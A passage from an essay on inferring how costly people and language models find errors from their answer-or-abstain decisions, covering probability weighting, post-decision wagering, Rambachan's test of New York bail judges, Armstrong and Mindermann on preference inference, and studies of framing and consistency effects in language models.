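The experimenter could also pay Ana in tickets for a single prize. Suppose she holds 50 of 100 tickets, and a right answer wins her ten while a wrong one loses her ten. If she maximises expected utility, only her chance of the prize matters, so her threshold should be 0.5 however little she values extra dollars. If it stays at 0.67, the curve of her utility for money isn't the cause. However, Reinhard Selten and colleagues reported in 1999 that paying people in lottery tickets did not make them neutral towards risk in practice.

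People also seem to distort probabilities. In prospect theory, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With the weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a 90% chance of a gain counts as 0.71 and a 10% chance of a loss as 0.17. Someone with these weights is indifferent between answering and abstaining at a credence of 0.9 if an error is 0.71/0.17, or about 4.2, times as bad as a success is good, but we would record a ratio of 9. If they are indifferent at a credence of 0.1, their ratio is 0.24 and we would record 0.11, which is too low.

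Probability weighting therefore makes people look too cautious when penalties are high and too bold when they are low, while an extra cost of error makes them look too cautious in both cases. The Haifa students who lost ten shekels per error fit neither pattern. Their threshold averaged 0.84, whereas the weights above would have raised it from 0.91 to about 0.97.

### Bets as a measure of awareness

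Neuroscientists faced the same problem in reverse when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. In *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (2007), Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey had people make a judgment and then bet a small or a large amount on it. One participant, GY, had damage to his visual cortex and reported seeing nothing in part of his visual field. When he judged whether something had appeared there, he was right about 70% of the time, yet he placed the large bet on only about half of his correct judgments. Persaud and colleagues concluded that he was unaware of the information he was using.

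Both bets paid even money, so someone who wanted to earn the most should have placed the large one whenever his credence was above 0.5. But if losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the threshold rises to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. Someone who knew he was right 68% of the time would then place the small bet every time. GY's accuracy was close enough to this threshold that loss aversion could account for many of his small bets.

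Steve Fleming and Ray Dolan tested this explanation in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (2010). They varied how visible a stimulus was and, independently, how much people could win or lose. Betting changed with the stakes even when visibility did not, mostly because people changed how confident they had to be before betting high. With stimuli near the limit of visibility, the bets also became less closely related to whether the judgments were right, so the stakes may have affected confidence too.

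Persaud and colleagues assumed people's attitude to losses and inferred their awareness, whereas we have been assuming their credences and inferring their attitude to losses. Fleming and Dolan's design helps with both inferences, because changing visibility while stakes stay fixed should mainly affect belief, and changing stakes while visibility stays fixed should mainly affect willingness to act on that belief.

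### Habit and wording

If Ana's threshold comes from a habit or a default, it should change with the format of the quiz even when the payoffs don't. An experimenter could give her one version in which the computer submits her answer unless she ticks "skip", and another in which it submits a blank unless she ticks "answer". The experimenter should also vary the penalty within each version. If raising the penalty from 1 to 3 moves her threshold from 0.5 to about 0.75 in both versions, she is responding to the penalty. If changing the default moves her threshold by 0.25 and raising the penalty moves it by only 0.02, the recovered ratio mostly reflects the quiz's format. Small language models came close to this second pattern when a prompt named the reply to use for abstaining.

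Habit can also carry over from one question to the next. After skipping four questions in a row, Ana may skip a fifth that she would normally answer. An observer can check for this by adding her previous decision to the regression. If her previous decision predicts her next one among questions with the same credence and payoffs, at least some of her skips come from habit.

### A taste for answering or for silence

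Ben and Carla, from the first section, both answer when their credence is above 0.75. Ben hates mistakes, and values a right answer at 10, silence at 0 and a wrong answer at −30. Carla likes silence, and values the same three outcomes at 10, 5 and −10.

Suppose each of them is now charged a fee worth 5 units for every blank. A blank is then worth −5 to Ben, so his threshold falls to (−5 + 30)/40, or 0.625. It is worth 0 to Carla, so hers falls to (0 + 10)/20, or 0.5. On any question where their credence is between these two values, Carla now answers and Ben leaves a blank.

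Changing the value of a blank by b moves the threshold by b/(c − w), where c is the value of being right and w the value of being wrong. The fee of 5 moves Ben's threshold by 0.125, so he values being right 40 units more than being wrong. His original threshold of 0.75 means he values a blank three quarters of the way from being wrong to being right, which is 30 units above being wrong and 10 below being right. For Carla, the same calculation gives 15 and 5. If the marks alone make an error 10 units worse than a blank, Ben's remaining 20 may reflect a dislike of error. The method assumes that the fee feels the same to both and doesn't change how they feel about answering. It would fail if, for instance, Carla took the fee as a sign that the examiner disapproves of blanks.

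### Could any cost explain the decisions?

These tests compare a cost of error with particular alternative explanations. We can also check whether a person's decisions are consistent with any cost of error at all. Rambachan's study of bail decisions in New York does this for judges who may know things about a defendant that the researcher doesn't.

A judge in his model releases a defendant when her estimate of the risk of a missed court date is below her threshold. The threshold reflects how bad she thinks needless detention is compared with a missed date. It may vary with characteristics such as race and age, but others, such as earlier missed dates, may affect only her estimate of the risk. The model also assumes that her estimates are accurate on average for defendants with the same recorded characteristics.

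Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age group, those with many earlier missed dates fail to appear 40% of the time when the judge releases them, while those with clean records whom she detains would have failed to appear at most 25% of the time. She estimated that everyone she released had a risk below her threshold, so the average risk in any released group is also below it, and the threshold is at least 0.4. Similarly, the average risk in any detained group is above the threshold, so the threshold is at most 0.25. No threshold satisfies both conditions, even if she had private information from the courtroom, because the group averages must still fall on the right sides of the threshold.

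If the two percentages were swapped, her threshold would lie between 0.25 and 0.4. Needless detention would then be between 0.33 and 0.67 times as bad to her as a missed court date.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, a total of 243,118 between 2008 and 2013. Grouping defendants with identical records would have left about four cases in each group, so they grouped defendants by ten levels of predicted risk. They ran the test under four assumptions about what may affect a judge's costs: nothing, race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. The minimum failure rate of 20% mentioned earlier corresponds to five of these judges.

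A judge with unusual values will pass the test if she applies them consistently, even if she considers needless detention a hundred times worse than a missed court date. If she fails, her predictions are inaccurate, her values vary in ways the test doesn't permit, or both. Rambachan and Ludwig note that family circumstances, which the data don't record, could make a judge fail wrongly if they made a defendant both more likely to miss court and, in the judge's view, worse to detain.

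One way Rambachan justifies the restriction is to let a judge's costs depend only on characteristics that the law or social norms allow her to consider. A judge who fails this version of the test either mispredicts the risk or gives weight to something she shouldn't. Passing is weaker evidence, because a loose upper limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court hides inconsistencies.

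Even when a judge fails, her decisions don't fully reveal her beliefs. Suppose the true risk is 80% in one group and 20% in another, so the odds are 4 and 1/4 and differ by a factor of 16. One judge believes the risks are 2/3 and 1/3, which are odds of 2 and 1/2. Another believes they are 3/4 and 3/7, which are odds of 3 and 3/4. Both judges think the odds differ by a factor of 4, so they underreact equally to the difference in risk. Rambachan's method can put limits on how much a judge underreacts, but that doesn't distinguish these two. The second judge believes the odds in each group are 1.5 times as high as the first does, and if she also tolerates odds 1.5 times as high, she will release the same people.

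### Preferences and irrationality

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) argue that this difficulty is general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a set of preferences plus a *planner*, which is whatever process turns preferences into behaviour. If the planner may be irrational in any way at all, every set of preferences is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. Here are four descriptions of someone who answers above a credence of 0.75:

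| Value of right, blank and wrong | How she decides |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, −3 | Picks the option with the highest expected value |
| −1, 0, 3 | Picks the option with the lowest expected value |
| 0, 0, 0 | Answers above 0.75 out of habit |
| 1, 0, −1 | Triples the odds of being wrong, then picks the highest expected value |

Preferring simple descriptions doesn't reliably rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for any description that fits, including the true preferences and planner, can also compute everything the person does. A few more lines can turn that behaviour into a description on which she wants the opposite, or wants nothing. These lines stay the same length however complicated the person is, so the odd descriptions are never much longer than the simplest one that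 fits. The true description may well be longer than they are, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes.

The usual reply is that we never start from behaviour alone. We may assume that Ana prefers being right to being wrong, that she acts on the credences she reports, and that, despite noise, she chooses better options more often than worse ones. The logistic regression then recovers her cost ratio. Rambachan's limits on what may affect a judge's costs play a similar role. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions work, but argue that we can't derive them from behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

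For Ana's quiz, I find it hard to worry about the description on which she wants to be wrong and always fails. No choice of hers could refute it, but everything else we know about people counts against it. The last description in the table, on which she triples the odds of error, is a more serious rival. Tripling the odds of error has the same effect on her choices as tripling its cost, at every credence and under every penalty, so no number of answers and blanks can separate the two. To separate them, we could offer Ana a choice between a prize if her private guess is right and the same prize if it is wrong. At a credence of 0.75, she will be indifferent if she triples the odds of error, but she should prefer to bet on being right if she only dislikes errors.

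Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) explored a more general remedy in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. If we know what people want in some tasks, we can learn how they decide in those tasks and use this to infer what they want in others. In their simulations, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the learned model of planning introduced errors of its own.

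### What a preference is

Whether the recovered number is really a cost also depends on what we think preferences are. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are mental states in which a person compares alternatives, taking into account everything that matters to her. Choices are evidence of these states but can't define them, because choices also depend on beliefs. If Ana writes "Sydney", she has chosen a wrong answer, but she doesn't prefer being wrong. On this view, a cost ratio of 3 can fit every decision she makes and still be false, because she might make the same decisions by tripling the odds of error instead.

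Johanna Thoma (2021) defends the opposing view in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*. She accepts that we need to know something about Ana's mind to describe her options. Ana sees herself as choosing between a blank and an answer that is probably right, not between a blank and "Sydney". But Thoma argues that once we have described the options as Ana sees them, we can still treat her preferences as a summary of how she chooses. Economists can then predict choices without taking a position on the psychology behind them, which may differ from person to person.

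Thoma seems right that accepting beliefs as mental states doesn't force us to treat preferences as mental states too. Her view also suits language models, since we can summarise a model's choices without deciding whether it has any evaluations. But we still need the experiments above. On Hausman's view, we need them to help find out which mental state produced the threshold, and on Thoma's, to find out which choices the summary covers. For example, if Ana's ratio of 2 holds only for $96 bets, it is a poor summary of how she answers questions.

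Hausman's view has an advantage when we want to help Ana rather than predict her choices. If her threshold comes from misjudged odds, she has a reason to welcome a correction. We can explain that reason only if we allow that what she wants can differ from what she chooses.

### Menus and question forms in language models

If a language model has a stable cost of error, irrelevant changes in how its options are presented shouldn't affect that cost much. Buchanan and Foster's experiments give some idea of how large such effects can be, although they concern financial risk rather than errors. They showed seven open-weight models each pair of investments twice, swapping the positions the second time, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times and so chose a different investment. This never happened when one investment was better in every respect. It happened in 14% of pairs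 when higher returns came with higher risk, and in 42% when the two investments were about equally attractive.

Averaging over both orders removes a constant preference for one position, but asking a model to reason first may not. When Llama 3.1 8B answered directly, listing an option first affected its choices about as much as raising that option's expected return by 4.5 percentage points. When it explained its reasoning before choosing, the effect rose to about 14 points.

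Adding a clearly worse third investment affected Gemma 4 31B the most. Its average score on this test corresponds to about a fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one of the original two investments over the other. If an equally irrelevant option changed Ana's odds of answering by that much, her indifference point could move from 0.70 to 0.95, and her apparent cost ratio from 2.3 to 19. A model can be sensitive to an added option but not to rewording, or the reverse. Gemma's estimated risk aversion hardly changed when Buchanan and Foster reworded the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the third option changed the odds by only about a fifth, but estimated risk aversion was 60 times lower when the prompt presented the investments in a compact table.

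Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, compared models' answers to different forms of question. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. In separate conversations, a model estimated the most this person would pay for an item and the price change that would make them indifferent between two offers. Suppose it says they would pay up to $400 for flight A, listed at $300, and up to $450 for flight B, listed at $380. Flight A is then worth $100 more to them than its price and flight B $70 more, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to match A. If the model says in another conversation that B would match A if it cost $20 more, its answers favour different flights.

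The two forms of question gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and favoured different offers in 2% to 12.5%. When Ford and colleagues fitted the single set of values closest to all of a model's answers, the remaining error was about 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments but 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant disagreements but the largest error for hotels. Its answers were probably so variable that the test missed many inconsistencies.

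The models were judging what someone else would pay. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people are also inconsistent about prices. But the method would work for costs of error. We could ask a model how many right answers make up for one wrong one, and separately how sure it must be before answering. Replies of "three" and "75%" agree, because a 75% threshold implies a ratio of 3. If the model instead said "three" and "95%", the second reply would imply a ratio of 19. An observer should then report both ratios, because their average, 11, might describe neither reply.

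### Predicting, endorsing and adopting a cost

Even a ratio that passes all these tests may be the wrong one to use when deciding for other people. A radiologist might treat a missed case of pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, the figure estimated earlier. We should use 6.7 to predict her next reading, but she may say that it partly reflects a fear of lawsuits and that 4 would be right, which would raise her threshold from 0.13 to 0.2. Her hospital may see harm from unnecessary antibiotics that she doesn't, and decide that 2 is right for its patients, which would raise the threshold to 0.33.

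We need different evidence for each number. Her decisions support the 6.7. For the 4, we would want to know whether she would still hold that view once she understood its consequences, including the extra cases she would miss. The 2 depends on what happens to patients and on how the hospital should weigh their interests.

Developers can use fine-tuning to choose a language model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0045 and another towards 0.0001. On new choices, they estimated 0.00456 and 0.000087. Their published standard errors put both targets just outside the 95% intervals, although Buchanan and Foster report that both lie inside. The estimates are still close, which suggests that the method can recover a known preference, but it doesn't show which target the model's owner should choose.

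Rambachan used the New York data to calculate what would happen if an algorithm replaced judges who had failed his test. He scored the results with a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, and varied the weights rather than inferring them from the judges' decisions. When the algorithm took over only the decisions at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, the results were at least as good as the judges' and up to 20% better in the worst case. When it took over every decision, they were up to 25% worse under some weights. Whether to automate the remaining decisions therefore depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly, and the judges' decisions can show at most how bad the judges think it is.
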